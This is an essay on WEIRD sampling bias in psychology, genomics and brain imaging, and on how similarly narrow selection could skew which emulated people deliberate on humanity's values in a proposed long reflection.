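# WEIRD samples in psychology as a warning for choosing who deliberates on humanity's values

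## The WEIRD finding and the proposal to let emulated people deliberate

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most of the subjects in psychology experiments. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label in *The weirdest people in the world?*, a review of studies that compare those societies with others. They argued that behavioural scientists had studied a small and unusual part of humanity and reported the results as facts about people in general.

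The same mistake could occur in choosing whose brains to copy into software. Some writers on the long-term future expect such copies of particular people to be possible one day. Some also hope that humanity will spend a long time working out what it values before it does anything it cannot undo. If both happen, copied people might do much of that work on everyone else's behalf. If only certain kinds of people are copied, their conclusions may reflect where they came from. Few writers have made this comparison directly, so much of it is extrapolated from experiments on living people to a technology that nobody has yet built for humans.

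### What the 2010 review argued

Almost all the subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, and many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. Statisticians call this a convenience sample because it is drawn from whoever is easiest to reach. Henrich and colleagues found that researchers seldom limited their conclusions to the people they tested, which made the narrow sampling a bigger problem. Papers in *Nature* and *Science* extended undergraduate results to the whole species, often in the title. Ordinary psychology papers did so implicitly, by describing a bias or a mental process without saying whose it was, and often gave no facts about the subjects beyond age and gender. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett had remarked that his colleagues would bristle if a leading journal added "of American Undergraduate Psychology Students" to its name.

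The review's more surprising claim was that these subjects were often at or near one end of the measured range, in domains as different as spatial reasoning, fairness and moral reasoning. The review compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, then Western societies with other industrialized ones, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans.

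In one experiment on direction, researchers showed Dutch speakers and speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, an arrow pointing either right, which was north, or left, which was south. They then turned each person around to face a second table with two arrows and asked which one matched the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed the same way relative to their bodies, while Tzeltal speakers chose the one that pointed in the same compass direction. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reported in *The Weirdest People in the World* (2009), a preprint of the review, that only three of 20 languages in a related comparison used the body-centred system as their single preferred one: English, Dutch and Japanese. On a simpler version of the task, four-year-old German children and great apes tended to use their surroundings rather than their bodies as the reference. Researchers still disagree about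 how to interpret these results.

The preprint also describes the reverse case. Suppose most psychologists had spoken Hai//om, the language of a foraging people in Namibia who also locate things by their surroundings. They could have tested their own adults and children and some apes, found the same habit in all three groups, and wrongly declared it universal. This is relevant to deliberation because a narrow sample from any society can mislead, and people in that society are badly placed to notice.

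Some of the review's evidence has held up less well than the rest, including its opening example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable effect. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not produce the illusion. Other animals experience it, and so do people born blind whose sight was later surgically restored. The older fieldwork is also inconsistent. In a 1905 study, two forest peoples in India showed a stronger effect than the English did. This seriously weakens the review's most famous example but has limited bearing on who should deliberate on humanity's values. Amir and Firestone treat culture's influence on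 political views and religious commitments as indisputable, and list its influence on moral reasoning among the questions still under debate.

In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) agreed that the imbalance in recruitment did real harm. But they suggested that people in different places may behave differently in economic games because they understand the situation differently, not because their psychology is deeply different. Henrich and colleagues had anticipated this kind of worry. They argued that the same methods had produced evidence of similarities in some domains and differences in others, so a critic could not accept the similarities and dismiss the differences. This is a fair answer to a blanket dismissal, but a misunderstanding may still be the better explanation for the results of any single experiment.

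Henrich and colleagues did not deny a common human nature either. They expected the full list of similarities between peoples to be long, but complained that nobody could tell the shared traits from the local ones with a database like psychology's. They also warned against reading their comparisons as a single scale running from least to most WEIRD, or as support for any one theory of why populations differ.

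### When a narrow sample is safe

Henrich and colleagues named two conditions, either of which would justify generalizing from a narrow sample to the whole species. Either there is good empirical reason to think that populations vary little in the trait, or the sample comes from near the centre of the human distribution, so that the result is at least close to typical.

Both conditions also apply to people chosen to deliberate. A small group could safely stand in for humanity if human values barely varied, or if the group's values were near the middle. But the second condition gives weaker protection here than in psychology. A psychologist who wants an average loses little by studying average people, but someone deciding what everyone should value may also have obligations to people far from the average. A group drawn from the centre would include none of them.

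The preprint allows one more use of narrow samples. If the question is whether something occurs in humans at all, any group will do. To show that some people break the rules of rational choice, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman needed to find only some who did. Moral inquiry may be partly similar. A small group of able philosophers might find many contradictions in ethical theories, and these would be real whoever found them. Deciding how to weigh loyalty against fairness seems less like this, unless there is a correct answer that any competent inquirer would reach.

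Henrich and colleagues' 2010 review left out personal values, personality traits and emotional expressiveness because researchers already expected these to vary between individuals and societies. It covered only traits that psychologists had largely assumed to be universal. It therefore does not show that WEIRD people hold extreme values, and evidence for that claim has to come from surveys of values. The review's findings on fairness and moral reasoning concern how people judge particular cases, which is relevant to how they would deliberate.

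In another way, the omission makes the warning stronger. Psychologists had some excuse for assuming that everyone sees lines or judges directions alike, but they expected values to differ from the start. Anyone who lets a narrow group speak for humanity therefore can't assume that values vary little. They would have to show that the group's values are near the centre of the human range, or that people's values converge after enough thought.

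The review also described how reliance on WEIRD subjects, and an audience much like them, had shaped which questions psychologists asked. This kind of distortion can occur even when nobody's answers are extreme. Henrich and colleagues noted that the field had shown rather little interest in family, food, religion, sacred values, sacrifice and ritual. A narrow group of moral inquirers could likewise reason impeccably and still never consider some of what matters most to other people.

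### Emulation and the long reflection

An emulation is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. In Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, the software reproduces the brain's behaviour in enough detail to preserve its function. The copy could therefore learn, work, form relationships and argue about ethics as the original would. Its owner could also copy it any number of times, or make it think faster by moving it to a faster computer. Oesterheld thinks emulation will probably be possible at some point, but that artificial intelligence not modelled on humans may arrive first and prevent an era of emulations.

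The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is of value before taking an irreversible course. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice* (2020). In his strategy, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level, then reflects, and only afterwards pursues its potential. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, in a passage reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, gave spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might warrant the wait. They also imagined that people might reflect "with the aid of improved cognitive ability". *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from Ord and perhaps a million years from the philosopher William MacAskill. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord did not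 intend the idea as an exact proposal.

Emulation would make such a project far quicker: ten thousand years of thought would take a century at a hundred times human speed, and a year at ten thousand times. It would also require fewer people, since one scan could yield a whole staff of inquirers. And someone who distrusts machine judgement might prefer minds that began as human ones. For these reasons, a few scanned people might end up deliberating for everybody, although neither the encyclopedia entry nor Oesterheld's paper proposes this.

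A deliberator here is anyone, biological or emulated, tasked with working out what humanity should value. The scanned pool is everyone whose brain has been scanned well enough to emulate, and the panel is the deliberators chosen from that pool. A fair lottery within the pool could make the panel resemble the pool, but could not include anyone who had never been scanned. Copying scanned people would not widen the initial range of values either, because all copies of one person begin with the same values.

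According to Oesterheld, the selection might be strong, because someone could scan a few exceptionally able and hard-working people and make millions of copies of each, and most other people could not compete with them for work. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* is the main source for this picture, expects roughly a thousand "clans" of copies to dominate the economy. Emulations would earn little more than they needed to run, and Hanson thinks this would move them away from the outlook of today's rich countries and towards the values of poorer nations, with more respect for religion, authority and hard work. A panel drawn from a narrow pool therefore need not be WEIRD. Oesterheld applies these forecasts to possible alien civilizations as well as to Earth, and would shift probabilities by only a few percentage points because of them.

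According to the EA Forum's summary, Felix Stocker and Hanson object to the long reflection because nobody could virtually eliminate the risk of catastrophe without first making large, irreversible choices about space settlement, world government and cognitive enhancement. The reflection is supposed to inform those choices. If they are right, the people who happen to hold influence early on, perhaps including the first emulations, would settle some of the biggest questions before any inclusive process had begun.

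### The 2025 exchange on choosing the first uploads

In 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposed emulation as a way to make advanced AI safe. A fast emulation of a person would be more capable than the original and would still care about most of the same things. The author suspects that this is essentially the only way to get a more capable mind that reliably wants what a less capable one wants. He or she wants each system to answer to one person and dismisses the idea of "human values" as Platonism, so the post does not propose a panel to speak for humanity.

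In the comments, the author extended the proposal to a group, suggesting that more than ten people be emulated once the technology had proved itself, and eventually perhaps everyone. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked what would happen if there are facts about how to turn vague moral feelings into definite preferences, but many emulated people lack the ability or inclination to find them. The author answered that some of them might succeed, and that at worst one would have to choose the first few batches "for philosophical competence" so that nobody locked in a mistake.

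Dai granted that this would ease the fear that people with the resources of whole galaxies would use them to do terrible things. But many people would oppose the plan because the candidates' views would represent neither humanity nor the objectors themselves. For example, Dai wrote that philosophical competence "is highly correlated with or causes atheism", so atheists would be heavily over-represented among the first uploads.

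Dai offered no figures and left open whether competent reflection causes atheism or only correlates with it. If it causes atheism, a panel of atheists may have arrived early at a view that others would reach with the same time and skill. If the two are only correlated, perhaps because people with philosophical training tend to come from secular backgrounds, then a test of competence also selects for upbringing. Someone looking at the finished panel could not easily tell which had happened. It is also unclear who would write the test.

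The author did not respond to the point about representation. When asked why the first uploads would bother to upload anyone else, the author replied that they personally, if included, "would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists in the second batch", meaning members of the community around LessWrong. This was a passing remark in a comment thread, not a policy, but it shows how easily a pool can grow through its members' acquaintances, even if nobody intends to exclude anyone.

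Dai's objection is about choosing a panel, where someone picks deliberators on purpose for a quality they value. The lesson from psychology is about the pool the panel is drawn from, which can be skewed without anyone intending it. The researchers who relied on undergraduates had mostly not set out to study undergraduates. Both kinds of selection could happen at once.

### The warning as four premises

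Stated in full, the warning runs:

1. Access to scanning selects a narrow pool of people.
2. The people in that pool differ morally from everyone else.
3. Deliberation does not remove the difference.
4. Others take the result for humanity's values.

The warning depends on all four claims. Cheap scanning offered everywhere would weaken the claim about access. A pool could also be narrow in wealth or schooling but ordinary in its moral views, and its narrowness would then do little harm to the conclusions. Research on who takes part in studies and how moral views vary can inform these questions, although nobody can yet observe a scanned pool.

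Psychology tells us less about deliberation. The experiments in the 2010 review mostly recorded how people respond to a task, whereas a panel would have centuries of subjective time to notice and correct its own habits. Whether it would do so depends partly on whether moral questions have answers that careful people converge on. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* assumes they may not, and expresses doubt that even one person's values always converge.

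The last premise is where the analogy with psychology is closest, but also where the stakes differ most. A panel could report its findings as only the considered views of a dozen named people, leaving everyone else free to discount them. When psychologists overgeneralized, colleagues could correct them by testing other populations. Correction would be much harder if a panel's conclusions had already guided the settlement of other star systems. If the emulated people pursued their own values without claiming to speak for humanity, they would avoid the false generalization. The complaint against them would then be about power. Another commenter on the post argued that uploading allows larger differences in power than any in history, and that large differences in power have usually led to abuse.

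## Counts of who takes part in psychology studies

Five audits published between 2008 and 2026 recorded the country of each sample in a few years of leading psychology journals. Because they span the introduction of the WEIRD label in 2010, they also give some idea of how much a field changes once its members know their samples are narrow.

### Five audits

In *The neglected 95%* (2008), Jeffrey Arnett examined six American Psychological Association (APA) journals from 2003 to 2007, each a leading one in an area such as developmental or health psychology. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) reports that 68% of the samples came from the United States. The United States, other English-speaking countries and Western Europe together supplied 96% of the samples but held about 12% of the world's people. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, two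 thirds of the American samples and 80% of the samples from elsewhere consisted of university students.

*Psychology research is still fixated on a tiny fraction of humans* (Singal, 2018) reports what Mostafa Salari Rad and colleagues found when they examined every *Psychological Science* article from 2014 and the last three issues of 2017. Among the 2014 papers that described their subjects, about 58% of samples were American and 94% were Western, a category that included Israel. The 2017 figures were not much better. More than 72% of the 2014 abstracts gave no information about the population, and over 85% of the studies didn't discuss how culture might have affected the findings.

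Arnett later repeated the 2008 audit with Amber Thalmayer and Cecilia Toscanelli, using 3,447 articles published in the same six journals from 2014 to 2018. The American share of samples had fallen to 62%. Other English-speaking countries supplied 14%, Europe 17% and Asia 4%, while Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1% or less. Europe's gain offset nearly all of the American decline, so the combined Western share fell only from 96% to about 93%.

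The American share depends partly on how samples are counted. To match the 2008 method, Thalmayer and colleagues counted each country once per article, so a paper with six American studies and one foreign study scored as half American. Counting every sample separately raised the American share for 2014 to 2018 to 67%, and raised it from 60% to 74% in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Webster and colleagues covered more journals over a longer period and found a slightly faster move away from American content. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that Webster's team had sorted papers only into American and not American, a method that treats a new Dutch sample and a new Nigerian one alike.

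Those audits all cover journals from American publishers. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 661 quantitative papers, with 1,293 samples, from five journals of the British Psychological Society from 2021 to 2023. Britain was the most common source of subjects, at 20%, followed by the United States at 17.7%. These journals relied much less on British subjects than the APA journals did on American ones, but 67.6% of their samples still came from the West. Asia supplied 9.9%, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%.

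The papers did not name a country for another 13.1% of the British samples. Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of these were Western too, since people tend not to explain what they regard as normal. If so, the Western share could be about 80%. They also count a study in 30 countries as 30 samples, so a few big international projects can raise the non-Western share considerably. The typical study may therefore be even narrower than the overall share suggests.

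In the latest audit, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined all 1,217 papers on human subjects that six leading psychology journals published in 2024. They found that 59% of the samples were American.

### Why subjects come from where the authors work

Singal suggests that the skew comes from convenience. College students are in the same buildings as the psychologists who study them, so a researcher can quickly recruit subjects by putting up a few flyers. If this is the main reason, subjects should tend to come from the same countries as authors, and in the APA journals the two match closely.

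| Journal, 2014–2018 | First authors at US institutions | Samples from the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Journal of Family Psychology* | 78% | 77% |
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 71% | 68% |
| *Health Psychology* | 64% | 64% |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 60% | 60% |
| *Developmental Psychology* | 59% | 55% |
| *Journal of Educational Psychology* | 57% | 55% |

Part of this match comes from the method. When a paper did not name its subjects' country and all its authors worked in one country, Thalmayer and colleagues assumed that the subjects lived there too. Petrutiu and colleagues put such samples in a separate category and found a looser match. Chinese institutions had 7.6% of first authors and China had 6.8% of samples, but Australia had 9.2% of first authors and only 3.9% of samples. The United States had a larger share of samples than of first authors, possibly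 because researchers in other countries can now recruit American subjects online.

Management research shows a similar pattern. The review *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* reports a clear association between the diversity of authors and the diversity of samples, and authors from less WEIRD regions often studied people in their home countries. But in the review's main group of journals, American samples were the most common wherever the authors worked, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Authors might also use American samples because the data already exist or because they think editors want them.

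Psychologists who publish in top journals are disproportionately American. Thalmayer and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans now make up a fifth to a quarter of the world's psychologists, down from about 80% in the 1980s. Yet Americans were first authors of 64% of the APA articles, and 82% of the journals' editorial board members worked at American institutions. Many regional journals publish research on other populations, but the work that most influences the field depends on who gets into the top journals and whom those researchers find it easy to study.

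An emulation project could easily end up with a similarly skewed sample if it mostly scanned people who lived near the scanners. Making it easy to take part remotely would not necessarily help. Many psychologists have replaced students with workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, student samples fell from 67% to 39% of American samples, while Mechanical Turk samples rose to 43%. These workers tend to be younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population. The differences in religion and politics would matter a great deal in a study of what people value.

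### How little awareness changed

Psychologists have long known about the problem. The 2010 review by Henrich and colleagues had been cited more than 17,000 times, according to the 2026 audit by Petrutiu and colleagues. Yet the American share of samples went only from 68% to 62% and then to 59%. If those figures are comparable, the share fell nine percentage points in roughly two decades. At that rate, it would take more than another century to reach 5%, about the American share of the world's population.

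The warnings may have contributed little even to this modest change. In the six APA journals, the American share of first authors fell from 81% in 1988 to 73% in 2003–2007, before Arnett's article appeared. Thalmayer and colleagues think the article spurred researchers to act, and they may be right, but the earlier trend could have produced much the same change by continuing.

Efforts to make journals more international have had mixed results. The society behind *Child Development* had sponsored special issues and a conference on neglected regions. Yet Thalmayer and colleagues found that in 2018 the mix of countries its authors came from was indistinguishable from that of *Developmental Psychology*, a similar journal that had apparently made less effort, though this is only one year of one journal. *Psychological Science*, whose publisher has an explicitly international mission, did somewhat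 better, with 49% of first authors in the United States and 7% in Asia, but it still had almost no first authors from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

Researchers have improved how they describe their samples much more than how they recruit them. Martingano and colleagues found that papers describe their subjects substantially better than in 2014, though many still omit race, education or economic status. Authors now almost always justify their choice of sample. This fits with researchers making the easiest changes first, since adding a sentence about the sample takes a minute, while recruiting in another country takes money and contacts. Uskul, Thalmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Psychological Research in the Majority World*, list obstacles that awareness doesn't remove, including the cost of visas and unreliable electricity.

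A journal's rules can do more than general appeals to change who gets studied, but perhaps only on the points the rules cover. The editors of the *British Journal of Health Psychology* have said they do not want studies that rely solely on students. In the British audit, only 8.8% of the journal's samples were all students, though it mostly covers patients anyway. It also had the highest share of Western samples of the five journals, at 81.2%.

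If the people running an emulation project behaved like psychologists, they would readily admit that they had scanned a narrow group of people but do much less to widen it. A quota, or a budget for scanning people in particular places, would be a stronger safeguard than admitting the problem. Rad and colleagues proposed something similar for journals, a target of at least half of papers on non-WEIRD populations.

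Psychology's skew results from thousands of separate decisions by researchers with small budgets, none of whom could correct it alone. There is some reason to be more hopeful about emulation, because a single organization could choose all the members of a panel at once. The organization would also have to give the people it added real influence. Uskul and colleagues criticize international projects in which researchers from poorer regions only collect data and have little or no say over the hypotheses.

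### Sherman's defence of convenience samples

Some psychologists think the criticism of narrow samples has gone too far. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, argues that basic research often needs no representative sample, because its purpose is to test a theory. Some studies test only whether an effect can occur, not how common it is, and Henrich and colleagues also accepted narrow samples for that purpose. Biologists who study how cells work use genetically identical mice raised in identical conditions, even though most mice are different, because uniformity reduces random variation and makes an effect easier to see.

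Sherman gives the example of a theory that people rely more on stereotypes when their minds are busy. A psychologist could ask some students to count backward by thirteens while forming an impression of somebody. If they stereotype more than students who aren't counting, the result supports the theory. It does not establish that the effect occurs in everyone, though Sherman admits to having often written as if such results did. Sherman recommends more careful language and sees no need for a different sample.

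Convenience samples also need not be WEIRD. By Sherman's reasoning, a researcher in Manila should feel as free to study local students as one in California does. Sherman's own pool of subjects was about 67% white at Northwestern University and is now about 15% white and 60% Asian at the University of California, Davis, though nobody in the laboratory set out to change it. This is a fair defence of much laboratory work, and it partly weakens the criticism from the audits, since many of the studies they count may not have needed a broad sample.

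But the defence does not apply to a panel whose task is to report what humanity values. Like an opinion poll, such a report estimates something about a population, and it will be wrong if the people left out would have answered differently. Sherman accepts that research intended for practical use needs a sample representative of the people it is for. A treatment first tested on identical mice must still be shown to work in a representative group of patients. A panel's conclusions would also have a practical use if everyone else were to act on them.

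Another of Sherman's arguments applies better to choosing who deliberates. In a 1981 experiment, Chaiken and Baldwin identified University of Toronto students with either firm or weak attitudes about environmentalism, and induced them to act for or against the environment. Those with weak attitudes shifted their views to match what they had just done, while those with firm attitudes did not. Sherman points out that this finding should apply to any group with weak attitudes, even if its members differ from Toronto students in other ways.

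A narrow panel might likewise discover how a certain kind of argument changes people's minds, and the discovery might hold far beyond the panel. But nobody could learn from the Toronto experiment how many people in the world have weak attitudes about the environment. To get from a mechanism to a claim about humanity, somebody would still have to find out what other people believe and how firmly. They would also need to test the assumption that the mechanism works the same way in every population.

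*Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology* (Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2025), a published reply to Sherman, supports the use of convenience samples but argues that researchers should always state how far their findings generalize. Kroupin and colleagues think this matters even when a study is not meant to reach a general conclusion, because it affects how others interpret and apply the work. The same advice would suit a panel that began exploring ethics without intending to speak for anyone, but whose conclusions other people later adopted.

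Sherman also holds that psychology needs diverse scientists more than it needs diverse samples, at least in basic research. A narrow set of subjects limits how far a finding applies, but if the scientists are too alike, some questions never get asked. Scientists and their subjects are usually different people, but deliberators would fill both roles, because they would choose the questions and consult their own moral intuitions for answers. So even someone who fully agrees with Sherman about samples has a reason to want a varied panel.

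### From headcounts to results

A headcount alone can't show whether the skew changes any result, because that also depends on how much people's answers vary. If a scanned pool came mostly from one country, that would be a good reason to compare its members' values with other people's, but it would not show that those values were unusual.

Country is also a crude measure of who somebody is. The auditors assigned authors to countries by employer, and Petrutiu and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which more than 30% of academics worked outside their place of birth. A participant pool scanned entirely in California could include people who grew up in a dozen countries.

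A pool could include the right proportion of people from every country and still consist almost entirely of university graduates, whose schooling tends to bring them culturally closer to Americans. Much of the published research would not reveal this skew. In the British journals, authors reported their subjects' education only 53% of the time and their economic status only 26.5%.

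## Who gets access to brain scanning and similar technologies

Nobody has yet emulated a human being, so any forecast of who would be scanned has to start from existing technologies. MRI machines, brain-imaging studies and genetic databases all reach some people much more than others, for partly different reasons. How well each predicts access to emulation depends on what a scan would involve.

### What a scan would take

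An emulation must reproduce what goes on inside a brain as well as how the person behaves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. If a project left some people out of scanning, their written records would therefore be a poor substitute.

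Brain emulation involves recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a computer model that fits both. Activity must be recorded in a living brain. To map the wiring, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one under a microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

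In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. At 166,000 neurons, it is the largest brain map so far. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say mapping one is not yet possible.

Estimates of what it would take to scan or emulate a human brain differ enormously, partly because they cover different things. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) calculates how long the imaging alone would take with $100 million worth of microscopes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates the cost of both the wiring map and the whole emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post written with the help of an AI model, assumes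 that advanced AI has already automated the tracing. The lowest figure comes from a talk by Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, included in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collins and colleagues | Imaging with electron microscopes | $100 million of microscopes | 1,667 years |
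| Collins and colleagues | Swelling the tissue, then imaging it with light microscopes | $100 million of microscopes | 34 years |
| Schons | First full wiring map | About $100 billion | None given |
| Schons | First emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* | One scan, with tracing automated | $1–2 billion in microscope parts | 1 year |
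| McIntyre, at the Foresight Institute workshop | One scan of every synapse | Under $100 million | Within a year |

At the faster rate Collins and colleagues calculated, finishing in one year would take about $3.4 billion worth of microscopes. That is fairly close to the LessWrong estimate and far above McIntyre's. The best guess is that an early scan would cost billions of dollars. But Collins and colleagues stress that nobody has yet built the faster pipeline, and that the problem of cutting up swollen tissue without losing information is still unsolved.

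Running an emulation would be expensive too. One emulation at ordinary human speed would occupy an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, according to the LessWrong post. By the post's middle estimate, 1% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run about 20 emulations. An early panel might therefore be very small even if many people had been scanned.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. A generic emulation would lack any particular person's memories or personality, so it would not be an emulation in the sense that matters for a panel. But if the combined data came mostly from one population, the model might later fit people from that population better than others.

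### MRI scanners

MRI has been widely used in medicine since the 1980s but is still scarce in much of the world. *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* cites a 2025 International Atomic Energy Agency count of about 126 machines in low-income countries and 32,814 in high-income ones. High-income countries have about 260 times as many machines for about twice as many people. According to *Multidimensional correlation magnetic resonance imaging in low- and middle-income countries*, high-income countries had 15% of the world's population and nearly 70% of its MRI machines in 2016, which works out to about 13 times as many per person as in the rest of the world.

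*Low field, high impact* reports that 16 West African countries had 84 scanners for 372.6 million people in 2018. The United States has about 178 times as many scanners per person. Japan has even more, so access follows wealth and industry, and there is little sign that being Western matters in itself.

Price is an obvious cause. *CEST MRI*, a review of a technique for imaging the spine, puts a standard MRI scanner at over $1 million. Service contracts are often unaffordable. Hospitals also need a suitable building, money for running costs, and staff who can operate the scanner and interpret its images, so a donated scanner would solve only part of the problem.

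The main remedy so far is the low-field scanner, which uses a weaker magnet. Low-field scanners start at about $80,000, and some are portable and do not need a specialist technician. The 2025 count suggests that they have not yet closed much of the gap, although it does not count them separately from standard scanners.

Access to MRI is an imperfect guide to access to emulation. Hospitals need MRI scanners near their patients year after year, but a person would need only one scan to be emulated, and a preserved brain can be transported. All the world's emulation equipment could be in one city and still serve people from everywhere, provided that somebody near each of them could preserve the brain soon after death. Preservation also takes trained staff and reliable facilities, so some of the same obstacles would remain.

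### Brain-imaging samples

Research subjects tend to come from places that have scanners. *The Realization of Portable MRI for Indigenous Communities* says research machines have mostly gone to academic centres that can afford them, which leaves out people who live far away. According to *Low field, high impact*, poorer countries carry over 70% of the world's disease burden but produce only a small percentage of neuroimaging papers. It attributes the low output to a shortage of trained people and data systems as well as scanners.

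Samples can be unrepresentative even in a country with plenty of scanners. In *Sample composition alters associations between age and brain structure* (2017), LeWinn and colleagues examined scans of 1,162 American children and adolescents. They reweighted the sample, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily, to match the US census on socioeconomic status, race and ethnicity, and sex. Parts of the brain appeared to mature earlier in the reweighted sample than in the original. The mix of families had affected a finding about anatomy, where background might be expected to matter less than it does for opinions.

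Reweighting a sample can't represent a group that has no members in it. Researchers could include such groups by taking portable MRI scanners to remote communities. *The Realization of Portable MRI for Indigenous Communities* expresses this hope for the United States and Canada. No portable machine can scan a brain for emulation, which needs detail tens of thousands of times finer than MRI provides.

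### Genetic databases

A genetic study needs only some blood or saliva, so equipment is much less of an obstacle, but the samples are still very skewed. Popejoy and Fullerton's *Genomics is failing on diversity* (2016) reported that people of European ancestry made up 96% of participants in genome-wide studies in 2009 and 81% in 2016. Most of the improvement came from studies of Asian populations in Asian countries, while the shares of African, Latin American and Indigenous people hardly changed. Fatumo and colleagues' *A roadmap to increase diversity in genomic studies* (2022) put the European share at about 86% in 2021. If the counts are comparable, some of the earlier progress was lost.

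The Asian gains suggest that samples become more varied when more countries do the research. This fits the pattern in psychology, where researchers mostly study people near them. But a laboratory's location does not explain which people agree to take part when invited.

UK Biobank, a British health and genetics database, invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within roughly 25 miles of one of its assessment centres. Only 5.5% joined. Fry and colleagues found in 2017 that the volunteers lived in less deprived areas, smoked less and reported fewer illnesses than the general population. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower among male volunteers and 56% lower among female volunteers than among other British people of the same age and sex.

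These differences are large for a free study in a country with public health care, and they had little to do with ethnicity. About 95% of the volunteers were white, close to the national share for their age group, so checking only ethnic balance would not have revealed a problem.

The bias could be worse for emulation, because letting someone slice up your brain is a much bigger commitment than taking a blood test. People who have already signed up for brain preservation might be the first to accept, and their attitudes to death or technology are probably unusual. Others would refuse for religious or personal reasons, however easy or cheap the scan became.

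Some groups have good reasons to refuse researchers. Mello and Wolf (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2010) recount how members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. Arizona State University eventually paid a settlement. A brain scan would contain far more information than a blood sample, including things the person had never told anyone, so people with little reason to trust the scanning organization would have even more to fear.

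The US government's All of Us programme did much better by deliberately recruiting people whom medical research had neglected. Its investigators reported in *Nature* in 2024 that 77% of the participants whose genomes they had released came from such communities, and that 46% belonged to under-represented racial or ethnic minorities. This is good evidence that recruiters can reduce the skew when that is part of their job, although the programme does nothing to include people outside the United States.

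### Three ways of allocating scans

If companies sold scans to anyone who could pay, at a billion dollars or more each, the customers would be governments, large firms and a few of the richest people alive. Of the WEIRD biases (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), this would repeat the bias toward the rich most strongly. It would also tend to repeat the biases toward educated people and industrialized countries, because most great fortunes belong to educated people in industrial economies. The Western and democratic biases would be weaker, since there are billionaires in Shanghai, Mumbai and Riyadh. The pool would be far narrower in wealth than a class of psychology students, but might include more nationalities.

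Falling prices would let more people take part, but not necessarily with an equal voice. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, imagine a market in which providers offer emulations of different quality and speed. Wealthy customers could buy accurate, fast ones, while people who bought cheaper ones might live with mental impairments. On a panel, a member who thought ten times faster than the others could prepare ten arguments in the time each of them prepared one. Linssen and Koene note that competition might lower prices but a monopoly could keep them high. They suggest a legal minimum standard of quality.

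Psychologists studied their students because the students were nearby, and recruiting people near the laboratories would come closest to repeating that mistake. With laboratories where they are today, the people scanned would again be Western, educated, and from industrialized, rich and democratic countries. The participants in the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop included people from nine universities, all in the United States or Western Europe. Laboratories might even find enough participants among their own staff. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a simplified simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, and Schons reports that they estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain.

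A public programme could offer scans free and reserve places for particular groups, as All of Us did. That would reduce the skew toward rich and educated people within a country. But a national programme would probably serve its own residents, so a pool from a rich Western democracy would still be Western, industrialized and democratic, and even its poorer members would be rich by world standards. Governments already pay for much of the underlying research. The US National Institutes of Health awarded 11 brain-mapping grants that it expected to total $150 million over five years, according to NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects*. Taxpayers who funded the technology might well expect first access to it.

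An international programme could get around this by giving every region a share of places. But even if places were free, some people would be more willing to take part than others, as happened with UK Biobank. A poor country's places might also go mostly to English-speaking graduates in the capital, because they would be easiest for a foreign organization to reach.

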